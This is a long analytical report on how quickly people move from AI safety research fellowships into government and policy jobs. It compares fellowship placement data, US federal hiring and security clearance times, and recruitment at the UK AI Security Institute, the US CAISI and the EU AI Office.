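Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. This estimate is similar to MATS's figures but much less reliable than the count of repeat fellowships. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and told a reader that the classification involved "eyeballing it a bit". About 30 people (4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, and Clay doesn't say whether the 80% includes them.

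The missing profiles matter even more. If the 647 people are half of all alumni, the true share still in the field could be from 40% to 90%, depending on what the other half are doing. If they are a third, the range is 27% to 93%. People who have left the field have less reason to mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, so the real figure is more likely to be below 80% than above it. Also, roughly a third of the entries come from four programmes for governance or journalism, so the sample isn't limited to technical researchers.

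LinkedIn profiles usually give start and end dates for each job, so they could show how many months passed between a fellowship and a first salaried job. Clay didn't calculate this, though the post suggests measuring how many alumni remain in the field after one, two and three years.

Kairos gives an estimate of speed. It used an AI agent to look for former participants in its programmes who now had full-time jobs in AI safety, then checked the results by hand. It found about 80 people at organisations it considers central to the field, a deliberately conservative count. Kairos doesn't state how many participants it searched for, so readers can't calculate a placement rate from this count.

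Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants take 5 to 9 months to start having an impact, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, with more people leaving university or well-paid jobs to enter the field. The estimate covers only the strongest participants, perhaps the top tenth in SPAR's case, and "impact" need not mean a salaried job. One to two years may now be too long an estimate for those people, but this doesn't show that the typical SPAR participant, let alone the typical applicant, enters the field any faster.

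## What official records show about government hiring and vetting times

The US government records how long it takes to fill a job, whereas research programmes seldom record how long their graduates take to find one. The government's average was 101 days in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026). OPM's target is 80 days for both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027. The plan, dated March 2026, gives no newer average.

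An average federal hire takes a little over three months, although a security clearance can add most of a year for some posts. If someone takes several years to get into government, most of that time must come before the successful application or after the first day at work.

### What the 101 days include

OPM (2024) measures hiring time from the date a manager validates the need to fill a post to the new employee's first day. The total therefore includes the time taken by any background check that a candidate must pass before starting work. OPM also asks agencies to report the time before and after the tentative offer separately.

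The applicant's wait is usually shorter, because the measured period begins before the agency posts the vacancy notice. But the average leaves out time spent on earlier, unsuccessful applications.

Treasury's ARC, an office that handles hiring for other agencies, breaks OPM's 80-day hiring model into steps. The last four are 3 days for the tentative offer, 10 for security and other pre-employment checks, 2 for the official offer and 14 before the first day. These total 29 days, leaving 51 for everything from validating the need for the hire to choosing a candidate. A full security clearance at any level takes far longer than 10 days on average, so the model fits only jobs that people can start without a full clearance.

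Agencies have long missed the 80-day benchmark. Federal Times (2020) reported averages of 105.8 days in 2016 and 2017 and 98.3 days in 2018, when the benchmark was the same. By 2020 OPM had begun counting every vacancy filled, including those agencies never posted on USAJOBS, so small differences between these years and 2024 don't mean much.

The average is also a poor guide to any one kind of job. OPM's dashboard of hiring times covers occupations that the government considers mission-critical, which may not include junior AI policy posts. At the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, hiring for occupations such as contracting and information technology took an average of about 103 days in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's Office of Inspector General. That was slightly over GAO's internal targets of 98 and 101 days.

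Even that number is not fully reliable. The inspector general found that GAO had left some data out of its calculations and had been inconsistent about when the hiring process started, according to *The watchdog gets watched* (Newhouse, 2026). If GAO, which audits other agencies, has trouble measuring its own hiring times, other agencies probably do too.

### How long a security clearance takes

Vetting for a security clearance has three phases. In the initiation phase, the agency reviews the applicant's background form and sends it to investigators. After the investigation phase comes adjudication, when officials decide whether the findings make the person eligible for access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations.

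The most complete recent averages are for employees of defence contractors. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reported them from a DCSA presentation in 2026.

| Phase | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Decision | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

At both levels the decision takes longer than the investigation, so faster investigations would have a limited effect on the total time. If DCSA halved the time for a Top Secret investigation, the whole process would still take more than six months.

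Adding the 243 days to the 101 days of an average hire does not give a reliable estimate of how long it takes to get a job with a Top Secret clearance. The sum counts some time twice, because time-to-hire already includes checks made before the first day, and most people can start work before their vetting is over. The 243 days also apply to contractors' staff, who may already be on the payroll while waiting for a clearance, whereas a candidate for a civil service post may still be waiting for a final offer.

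Clearance times are also hard to compare across years. Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, testified for GAO that initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114, and that the average had been rising since fiscal 2022. The 206-day average covers only the fastest 90% of cases, while the newer 243-day figure covers all cases, so the difference between them doesn't show that the process has slowed.

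Vetting appears to have sped up. The Performance Accountability Council runs the government's vetting reforms. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 reports that investigation times for high-risk posts, which include those with Top Secret clearances, fell from 157 days to 60. Times for moderate-risk posts, which include those with Secret clearances, fell from 68 days to 40. The council also reports that the full process has been getting quicker since fiscal 2025.

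The council's investigation figures still leave out the slowest tenth of cases, and a small number of very slow cases could account for a gap as large as the one between its 60 days and DCSA's 97 days for contractors. If both figures came from the same set of Top Secret investigations, the slowest tenth would have to average 430 days, since nine cases at 60 days and one at 430 average 97. The 430 days is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the two figures cover different groups of people. Someone with one of the slowest cases might wait well over a year.

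The council expects its published times to rise later in 2026, when it starts counting every case. Actual times could also rise, because the number of investigations pending at DCSA grew from about 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter. Part of the increase came from alerts about people who already had clearances, and part from a surge in requests from the military and other agencies.

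### Starting work before the vetting is finished

According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80% of workers undergoing vetting start work on a preliminary determination, before the final decision. An agency can make this determination once it has clean forms, fingerprints and the results of a few checks that tend to turn up problems early. The full investigation continues while the employee works.

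The council's chart of average times for these early decisions starts in late 2023 and has a scale that ends at 60 days. By the end of fiscal 2028, agencies are supposed to make most of these decisions within 45 days for high-risk posts and 25 days for moderate-risk ones.

The 80% figure is a rough estimate. No central database holds the information, so the council has to ask each agency for it, and only about half replied in the previous quarter. Agencies also measure the time in different ways.

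The council's 80% estimate covers all kinds of vetted workers, including contractors, which is a bigger problem for anyone planning a career in AI policy. Much of the rise in preliminary determinations in spring 2026 came from the Department of Agriculture, where Tier 1 cases, the lowest level of vetting, tripled. The Department of Homeland Security also doubled its Tier 5 cases, the level used for Top Secret posts, so early starts do happen in sensitive jobs, but the estimate doesn't show how common they are there.

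As ClearanceJobs points out, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision to fill a classified post. An official who joins a national security office before receiving one might spend several months on unclassified work.

Vetting delays mainly affect newcomers. When someone already vetted moves within the Department of Defense at the same or a lower level, DCSA takes about two days to accept the earlier result. A first government job that comes with a clearance could therefore shorten the wait to start the next one considerably.

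### Errors in the clearance data

All the figures for earlier years call for some caution. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics against the case records of seven agencies and found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had used these statistics to oversee clearances in April to June 2024. The seven agencies weren't a random sample, but they report on more than 90% of the people who hold clearances.

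The timing data were worse, with 36 of 42 statistics (86%) inaccurate. Thirty of those errors came from a single mistake at DCSA. The agency was supposed to exclude the slowest 10% of cases overall and calculate every average from the rest. It did that for the total time, but for each phase it excluded the 10% of cases that were slowest in that phase.

A small example shows why this made the process look quicker. Ten people apply for clearances, and eight of them spend 50 days in investigation and 50 days waiting for a decision. One has a 210-day investigation and a 50-day decision. Another has a 50-day investigation and a 200-day decision. The correct method drops the person with the longest total time, 260 days, and the average decision time for the other nine is 67 days. DCSA's method would drop the 200-day decision instead, giving an average decision time of 50 days.

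The mistake made the General Services Administration's average initiation time appear to be 28 days when it was 36. It affected the timing figures for 95% of the clearances completed across the government and lasted from fiscal 2020 until DCSA corrected its method, starting with data from October 2024.

The initiation figures also started too late, when the applicant submitted the background form. They left out the 3 to 10 days that people typically take to fill it in, and the further 2 to 5 days it took to correct and resubmit the form if the agency found an error. DCSA officials said they found errors in 5% of forms, while officials at the US Agency for International Development said 50%. A new definition, planned for fiscal 2026, includes this time.

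The reliability of these data was still among GAO's priorities in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. But errors of the size GAO found would not turn months into many years. The least accurate timing statistic was off by 63%, as GAO measures the difference. If the 243-day average for Top Secret clearances were too low by that much, the true average would be about 15 months, a serious delay but still shorter than a master's degree followed by a few rounds of applications.

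### Two timelines from vacancy to first day

The official averages allow a rough estimate of how long it might take to fill two federal jobs, one that needs no clearance and one that requires a Top Secret clearance before the new hire can start.

Both timelines use the 101-day average and assume that agencies complete the steps after the tentative offer in the 26 days OPM's model allows, which puts the tentative offer on day 75. The timeline for the second job replaces the ten days of checks with the 243 days that contractors' staff wait for a Top Secret clearance.

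| Step | No clearance (day) | Must wait for Top Secret (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Manager validates the need | 0 | 0 |
| Tentative offer | 75 | 75 |
| Checks or clearance finished | 85 | 318 |
| Official offer | 87 | 320 |
| First day at work | 101 | 334 |

The first job takes a little over three months, and the second, which requires a Top Secret clearance, takes 11. If the second job required only a Secret clearance, the new employee would start on day 288, after about nine and a half months. If the agency accepted a preliminary determination and made it in 60 days, the employee could start the Top Secret job on day 151, and the clearance process would continue for more than five months afterward.

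These are estimates for typical cases. The 101-day average includes some posts with long background checks, so a job without one might take less time. An agency might also take more than 26 days after the tentative offer, which would put the offer before day 75. The second timeline uses the contractor average as a stand-in for civil servants, whose cases could move faster or slower.

Even so, the hiring process alone doesn't make government slower than research. A successful MATS applicant waits four and a half months for a stipend and about seven for a salaried job, if one is available. A federal job without a clearance takes less time than either. A federal job that has to wait for a Top Secret clearance takes longer than this quick research path, but less than the 13 to 20 months for a fellow who accepts an extension and then goes straight into a job. The federal figures also include time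 before the vacancy opens to applicants, so the comparison slightly overstates the wait for government jobs.

Dana, the hypothetical statistics graduate, started her federal job after six months. Based on the official average hiring times, she could have started after three or four months. If the job had required a full Top Secret clearance before she started, she would have begun in about month 11, four months before her research job.

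These times are all from the US. Britain and the EU have their own recruitment and vetting systems, so US averages can't be used to predict how long an applicant there would wait.

### Few openings in 2025

The timelines run from a vacancy to a hire, so they don't cover most of an applicant's uncertainty, which is about whether a suitable vacancy will appear and how many applications it will take to get hired.

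The federal government had far fewer vacancies than usual in 2025. OPM expected about 317,000 employees to leave that year and counted 68,000 new hires. According to the Congressional Research Service, a February 2025 executive order called for a limit of one hire for every four departures, and these figures are below that limit.

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) gives higher figures than OPM for both departures and hires. The 22 large agencies that sent GAO their data reported about 378,000 departures and 127,000 hires between January 2025 and early January 2026. GAO's count of hires includes temporary staff, and its count of departures includes people who moved to another agency. GAO warns that its data may not match OPM's because of differences in dates and methods, but it doesn't explain why its count of hires is nearly twice OPM's. Either way, the workforce shrank, and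 the 22 agencies ended the period with 11% fewer staff.

Defense, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security made 68% of the hires in GAO's count. Exemptions from the hiring freeze probably explain much of that concentration.

Some science and technology agencies hired very few people. The National Science Foundation hired 41 and the Department of Energy hired 512. The Department of Commerce, which includes the government's centre for testing AI models, hired 3,698 people and lost 10,591. These totals cover every occupation, so openings in AI policy must have been a small fraction.

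When vacancies are scarce, a candidate can wait years for a job even if each hiring process takes only three months. Suppose a vacancy suited to Dana opens every two months and she has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one. She can have several applications open at once, so slow rejections don't delay her. On average, she will wait 20 months for the vacancy she wins, then about three more for her first day. If the government halves the number of vacancies, the 20 months become 40, but time-to-hire stays the same.

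Research applicants face the same problem when they reapply to fellowships, though the next round usually opens on a published date. A federal applicant can't know when a suitable vacancy will open or whether the agency's hiring committee will approve it.

### The early-career push of 2026

By spring 2026 the government was again trying to recruit Gen Z workers, a year after the administration had fired thousands of probationary employees (Rogelberg, 2026, *The federal government shed 385,000 employees last year*). Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, said that the government needed a stronger supply of early-career workers.

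In July, Kupor (2026), in *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, told agencies to plan for early-career staff, including interns and recent graduates, to make up at least 33% of their external hires in fiscal 2027. If hiring stayed at the 68,000 that OPM reported for 2025, about 22,000 hires a year would be early-career. Agencies must also reserve posts and money for technology staff, including people who work on AI.

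Kupor also wants agencies to make at least 60% of their new external hires in the competitive service from shared certificates, which are lists of candidates whom one agency or OPM has already assessed. Someone who narrowly misses a job at one agency could then get an offer from another without starting the application process again. This should help most with jobs that many agencies need to fill, and may do little for a specialist AI policy post that exists in only one office.

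Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, so it is too early to know whether agencies will meet these targets. The government also may not have fully reopened to newcomers. GAO noted in June that the government had extended the hiring freeze indefinitely, though GAO may have meant the committee approval now needed to fill vacancies. In the guidance, Kupor also asks agencies to put new posts outside the Washington area where they can, but much national AI policy work is in Washington.

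Newhouse (2026), in *OPM touts ‘hire-palooza’ event for early-career employees*, reported in October that an online hiring fair was open only to people already in the federal hiring process. Newhouse (2026), in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*, reported that Kupor and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, went to Texas Christian University in November to persuade students to consider federal careers. Applicants may face less competition if fewer young people want these jobs, but that won't help if there are few openings.

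### Grades and promotion

The US Tech Force, a recruitment programme that OPM launched in December 2025, lets some people in at a higher grade than Dana, who needed three promotions to reach grade 13. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported that OPM aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, mostly at grades 13 and 14 and with salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000.

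Tech Force recruits software engineers, data scientists, AI specialists and people with similar skills, so it could be a fast way into government for the people alignment research programmes want. However, it is mainly a programme for building and running technology, and a high grade in a technical job doesn't necessarily bring influence over AI policy. Fellowships that place people in agencies are another way in, but the work is different.

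Kupor wants people who start at lower grades to be promoted faster. In *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (Basch, 2026), he argued that even someone who has done a fantastic job for only six months should be able to move up. Ending the 52-week rule removes one obstacle, but Dana, who has no earlier experience to count, would still need about a year at each grade to qualify for the next. If she starts at grade 9 on day 101, she reaches grade 13 in about month 39, and hiring takes up just over three of those months.

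## Government institutes that hire alignment researchers

If government policy careers are slow to enter, the cause may be that governments hire slowly for every job or that policy jobs require particular experience. A few public bodies help to separate these explanations because they hire both technical researchers and policy staff. Researchers should take about as long as policy staff to join these bodies if slow government hiring causes the delay, but less time if the experience requirement does.

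### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to its *Careers* page, applicants for technical roles send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, and have two to four interviews, including a conversation with leadership. Applicants for non-technical roles also have two to four interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task.

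In June 2026 the AI Security Institute closed applications for its Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests and monitoring of AI models remain reliable as the models become harder to understand. The job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists six hiring stages, and candidates go through some or all of them. Applicants needed a record of relevant work, which could include blog posts, but the institute didn't ask for a degree.

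The institute's technical salaries range from £65,000 to £145,000, and it expected to pay most recruits to this team £85,000 to £95,000. AI companies can pay far more. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that recruiting is a challenge and that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work at the institute.

The institute can also hire under exceptions to the normal civil service recruitment rules. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this recruitment, piloted the exceptions there and has since extended the approach to other organisations, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes the exceptions, called "Class Approvals", as a way to hire more quickly while keeping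 interview and oversight standards. Neither source gives the number of days saved.

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. The institute's job advertisements don't always match this policy. *Research Scientist, AISI* applies the civil service rules to a technical job and rules out visa sponsorship.

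National security vetting may also be an obstacle for researchers from abroad. Not every role requires it, but a counter-terrorist check or Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting, a higher level, usually requires ten. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* describes a research post that required Security Clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting. Another notice copied by IT Jobs Watch, for research on chemical and biological risks, required Developed Vetting and so was largely restricted to UK nationals.

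Contract lengths are less clear. The institute asked applicants for one cyber security post to stay for at least 24 months, according to Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*. A job site lists DSIT's *Strategy and Delivery Adviser*, a non-technical post at the institute, as temporary. The Model Transparency notice does not give a contract length.

It has no timescale for hiring either. The AI Security Institute's *Apply to join AISI* says the institute used to assess all applications on a rolling basis, which would have spared early applicants the wait for a deadline.

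### A research post and a policy post in the same department

DSIT's *Senior Policy Advisor* vacancy is an ordinary policy job in the same department. The person hired will develop advice for ministers on copyright and AI.

| | Model Transparency researcher | Copyright policy adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Application | CV and application form | CV and personal statement |
| Screening call | yes | none listed |
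| Test | technical assessment | presentation at the interview |
| Interviews | research, behavioural, and final with senior leaders | one, on behaviours and strengths |
| Security checks | criminal record and baseline checks; eligibility for a counter-terrorist check strongly preferred | criminal record, baseline and counter-terrorist checks |
| Nationality | potentially any | UK, Irish and certain other nationals; no visa sponsorship |
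| Experience | hands-on work with large language models and visible technical output | policy or similar strategic work in any sector |
| Pay | £85,000–£95,000 expected | £44,620–£52,090 |
| Time from deadline to first day | not stated | not stated |

The researcher faces more stages than the policy adviser. If the institute does hire faster, it must move candidates through each stage faster or skip some stages. Policy recruitment can also include extra steps. Applicants for Jobs Go Public's *Policy Advisor*, another civil service post, had to pass an online verbal test before they could complete the application.

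The pay gap comes entirely from a technical allowance of £40,805 to £50,805, which the institute adds to a researcher's base salary. At the expected level, that base salary is £44,195, which is £425 less than the policy adviser's minimum.

The AI Security Institute seems to pay this allowance only to technical staff. Its *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* post, which involves running research projects and helping to set their direction, pays £44,620 to £52,090, the same as the copyright job.

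The same should be true of the nationality exemption, but the notice for the delivery adviser is contradictory. It lists the usual eligible nationalities, restricts the job to UK nationals, and then invites applicants of any nationality. Someone apparently left template text in it. An applicant from abroad would have to ask whether they are eligible.

The copyright post doesn't require a policy degree or previous government work. DSIT accepts strategic experience from industry, academia or charities, but it wants people who have led projects. The adviser will also manage staff. DSIT's *AI Science Senior Policy Advisor* post is stricter, requiring experience in science, research or technology policy. Someone leaving a technical fellowship might have enough relevant experience for the copyright post but not the science one.

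Neither the research post nor the copyright post is clearly for beginners. The Model Transparency team was open to a range of experience but expected to hire above the institute's lowest technical level, which pays £65,000 to £75,000.

If DSIT doesn't hire a good candidate for the copyright job, it may keep them on a reserve list for up to 12 months and offer them a similar post. This could save them from applying again, though they might wait most of a year for the offer.

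### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US centre (CAISI) evaluates AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

CAISI has recruited under direct-hire authority, which agencies use for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Hiring managers receive all candidates who meet the minimum qualifications, without scores or ranks, and veterans get no preference. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, an advocacy paper from the America First Policy Institute, argues that ranking rules stall ordinary federal hiring. Skipping those rules probably saves weeks rather than months, since OPM's model allows only 51 days for everything up to choosing a candidate.

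CAISI has used this power for both technical and policy work. It advertised for research engineers and scientists to test the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It separately advertised for a social scientist to manage partnerships with AI companies and the delivery of technical guidelines. Both posts required a two-page résumé, a drug test and a financial disclosure, and could involve a one-year trial period. NIST could extend either appointment for up to four years without another competition.

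Applicants for the lower of the two research levels needed a year of relevant experience equivalent to federal grade 12. The partnerships manager job required more senior experience, a year equivalent to grade 14, along with a social science degree or comparable knowledge gained through work.

If Dana, the hypothetical statistics graduate, gained all her experience in government and was promoted every year, she would complete a year at grade 12 in about month 39 and a year at grade 14 in about month 63. She would therefore reach the policy job two years later than the research job, even though NIST could use the same hiring power for both. The general gap between research and policy is smaller than this, because the partnerships job is a management post and a junior policy post would require less experience.

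Experience outside government also counts. A MATS fellow who completed a twelve-month extension would have more than the required 52 weeks of research, though NIST might not judge all of it equivalent to grade 12 work. CAISI doesn't accept education as a substitute for this experience, so a new PhD graduate would have to show that their doctoral research qualifies as experience.

Direct-hire jobs can still require a security clearance. CAISI's *Biologist lead large language model chemical biological security evaluations* position was open only to people who already had a Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence.

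NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a research scientist post at $120,579 to $195,200, with applications open from 4 to 29 December 2025. NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) advertised for a research scientist on the same team from 3 February to 3 March 2026. NIST may have failed to fill the first post or wanted more than one person. Neither notice gives a date for offers or a start date.

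None of the US centre's six teams was hiring when NIST updated *Careers at CAISSI* on 30 September 2026, and all employees must be US citizens. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months.

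Researchers may have other ways to work with the centre. Its Applied Systems team takes part in a research associateship programme with rounds in February and August. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentioned guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits, which could give a researcher access to the work without a federal job. But LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* concludes that the government's existing ways of bringing in outside experts are too slow and too limited for an AI crisis.

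### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act. It had 140 staff in 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The AI Office allows the clearest comparison between technical and policy-related work because it recruits technology specialists and legal officers through the same call. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) covers about 40 jobs, including some for operations staff and paralegals. Technologists and legal officers are in the same staff category (function group IV), start on one-year contracts and can stay for up to six years. Both must be EU citizens and know two EU languages.

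They also go through the same selection process. Applicants register in the EU's recruitment database and submit a form. When a vacancy arises, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches. It may invite those applicants to a computer-based test, an interview or both, but passing the test doesn't guarantee a job.

The Commission requires legal officers to have a master's degree in law and two years of relevant regulatory experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. For technologists, it lists specialisms such as model evaluation, interpretability and alignment, but does not require a particular degree subject or number of years in work. A law graduate would therefore need at least two years of work experience before starting the shared process, whereas a recent research fellow could apply immediately if they met the general requirements for the staff category.

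The deadline was 8 September 2026, two days after the one for MATS's winter round, which starts paying fellows in January 2027. The Commission expects to fill its jobs during 2027, if the budget allows, so a successful applicant could wait from just under four months to almost sixteen.

Technologists have had long waits before. Applications for the European AI Office's first specialist posts closed on 27 March 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. Recruitment was still under way eight and a half months later, on 12 December, when the European Commission published *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024), though some specialists may have started by then.

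Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that hiring for technical jobs took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Because these jobs were technical, the requirements of policy work can't explain the delay. The article attributes the hiring problems to bureaucracy, low pay, the citizenship rule and pressure to balance nationalities. One expert told Transformer that few Europeans had the right AI skills, so a shortage of candidates, rather than slow officials, may explain some of the delay.

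The December 2024 announcement also opened the Commission's first calls for legal and policy officers. Technologists had a head start only because the Commission had advertised their jobs about nine months earlier.

The European Commission has less freedom to set pay than the UK institute. Its *Policy Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice from the international partnerships department, lists basic pay of €4,449 to €5,034 a month in function group IV, the same group as the AI Office's technologists. According to Transformer, rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from industry, and at least two members of the AI Office moved to the UK institute in 2025.

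### Research fellows who join these institutes

LASR Labs, ARENA and ERA all have alumni at the UK institute, and LASR Labs also has alumni at the EU AI Office. None of the three programmes reports how many people took these jobs or how long they waited. The EU jobs may not have been technical.

Fellowships can help people get noticed by the UK institute. The Model Transparency team sees training at MATS or a similar programme as a useful sign in a research scientist, but does not require it. LASR Labs has had supervisors from three of the institute's teams, including Model Transparency. A fellow could therefore spend 12 weeks working with someone whose team later advertises a job. The fellow would still have to go through the formal selection process, but someone on the team would already know their work.

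LASR Labs doesn't name the US centre as an employer. Its citizenship rule would exclude any fellow who isn't American.

### Separating the employer from the kind of work

Of the three, the EU gives the strongest evidence that government itself causes delay, because technologists there have waited months and go through the same procedure as lawyers. The credentials for the legal and partnerships posts are evidence against this, since they add years of preparation that the technical posts don't require. The copyright post is an exception, because DSIT accepts experience from almost any sector.

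Vetting depends more on access to secrets than on whether a job is technical. In the UK, a researcher studying chemical and biological risks needs much heavier vetting than a copyright adviser.

It is unclear whether researchers get into government faster than policy staff once they apply, because none of the three institutes publishes separate averages for each group's time from application to first day. Even if the UK institute hires faster than the rest of DSIT, its special hiring powers could be the reason. A fairer test would compare researchers with policy staff hired under the same exceptions, and the Civil Service Commission's extension of its pilot to other organisations may eventually make that possible.

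## Placement records of policy fellowships and think tanks

Policy fellowships and think tanks let people start governance work without a civil service job, and many of their posts require no government experience. If these posts are also quick to get, governance work as a whole is quicker to enter than government careers.

### The Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its call for the 2027 cohort, which Binghamton University reposted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, had a deadline of 30 August 2026. The application process includes written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

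Successful applicants wait months before starting a policy job. According to Horizon, they first do ten weeks of remote, part-time training from January to March, during which they can keep their current jobs or finish their degrees. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in technology policy. In April and May they approach the organisations they would like to join, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview preparation. Fellows must therefore be selected a second time, by the host organisation. Most start in the summer, and Horizon pays no full-time salary until then.

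A fellow's experience determines the pay, the length of the term and the choice of hosts.

| Level | Typical experience | First term | Base salary (annual rate) | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | under 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 or more years of relevant work, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 | agencies, Congress, think tanks |
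| Senior fellow | 12 or more years, with extensive leadership | 12 months | $190,000 or more | agencies, Congress, think tanks |

Horizon also pays $17,000 towards benefits and can renew a fellow's term, for up to two years in total.

Horizon doesn't require policy experience, but new graduates without a PhD usually can't enter government directly through the fellowship. Dana, the hypothetical statistics graduate, would be a junior fellow. She could spend six months at a think tank, earning $39,000 before benefits, and would then need a renewal or another job.

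The fellowship saves much more time for someone with three years of relevant work. A salary of $130,000 is about the bottom of the range that the government's Tech Force offered for jobs mostly at grades 13 and 14, and Dana would not reach grade 13 by promotion until about month 39. But Horizon sets its fellows' pay, and a grade 13 salary doesn't give a fellow the responsibilities of a grade 13 official.

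Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, non-profits can pay the salaries of fellows who work in government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The host agency gets a full-time worker without funding a post, which probably helps fellows find placements even when agencies are hiring few people.

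A fellow may start work before entering government. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* describes a new master's graduate who was due to start in June at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, and move to the executive branch later. Georgetown doesn't say why the placement has two steps, but vetting could be a reason, since a think tank can employ someone while an agency completes its checks.

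### What Horizon's 100% placement rate measures

Horizon advertised a 100% placement rate to applicants for its 2026 cohort, in a call reposted by the listings site Opportunity Desk, and now reports "nearly 100%". Both figures measure how many fellows were matched with a host for a term that Horizon pays for, not how many were hired as employees. A match does show that a host chose the fellow from several candidates, and Horizon reports that most fellows get several offers.

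Horizon reports separately on what alumni do after the fellowship. Its 2026 call stated that 100% had gone on to full-time policy and public service positions or to graduate programmes. The 2027 call puts the share in full-time policy and government roles at over 90%. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that alumni are doing worse, because it leaves out graduate programmes.

Even 90% would be a very good result, but Horizon gives no date by which alumni had found these jobs, and it doesn't separate permanent posts from temporary ones or government from think tanks. The employers it names include the State Department, the Government Accountability Office and the Senate's commerce committee, so at least some alumni have stayed in government. The Washington Examiner found that two fellows, one at a House committee and one at the agency that runs export controls, received offers to continue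 in government.

These percentages are based on small numbers. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January, reports that more than 80 fellows had been placed since 2022 and that another 35, the largest cohort so far, would be placed in 2026. Some of the 80 were probably still in their terms, so there were fewer alumni. Horizon also chooses people it expects to do well, and some of them would have found policy jobs anyway.

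### Research fellowships at GovAI

GovAI, a think tank with offices in London and Washington, runs three-month fellowships that are much like alignment research fellowships. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field, then choose a question and work on it with a supervisor. They might produce a report, a journal article or an op-ed.

According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, the next Washington round runs from 18 January to 9 April and pays $21,000, or about $7,000 a month. MATS pays slightly less but also covers housing and meals. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offered £12,000 for 12 weeks in London. Neither programme requires a degree. GovAI welcomes promising undergraduates to the Washington programme, but it expected the best London candidates to have experience of graduate study, research or professional work in a related area.

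GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 81 fellows in 2025 and 18,000 applications, which implies an acceptance rate of about 0.45%. MATS accepted 5.7% of applicants to its summer 2026 round. The GovAI figure may be too low, because the 18,000 could include applications for its other programmes and for places in 2026. But if only half were for the 2025 fellowships, the rate would still be below 1%. GovAI's director gives the number of fellows as 74, which would make the rate slightly lower.

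In 2024, GovAI received 9,700 applications for about 36 places, so an applicant's average chance was 0.37%. In 2025 it more than doubled its places, and the average chance improved a little even though applications also rose.

A year after their fellowship, about 60% of GovAI's alumni hold longer-term roles in AI governance. This is one of the more useful placement figures for either field, because GovAI states when it measured the outcome and doesn't count temporary jobs as successes. Most of the other alumni are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. MATS's 75% is higher, but it covers all of AI safety and security and may include people on funded extensions. If MATS applied GovAI's definition to its own field, the gap could shrink or disappear.

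The 60% figure does not measure speed of entry. It also must be based on people who finished at least a year earlier, mostly in GovAI's smaller cohorts. With around 100 fellows expected in 2026, GovAI may find it harder to place the same share.

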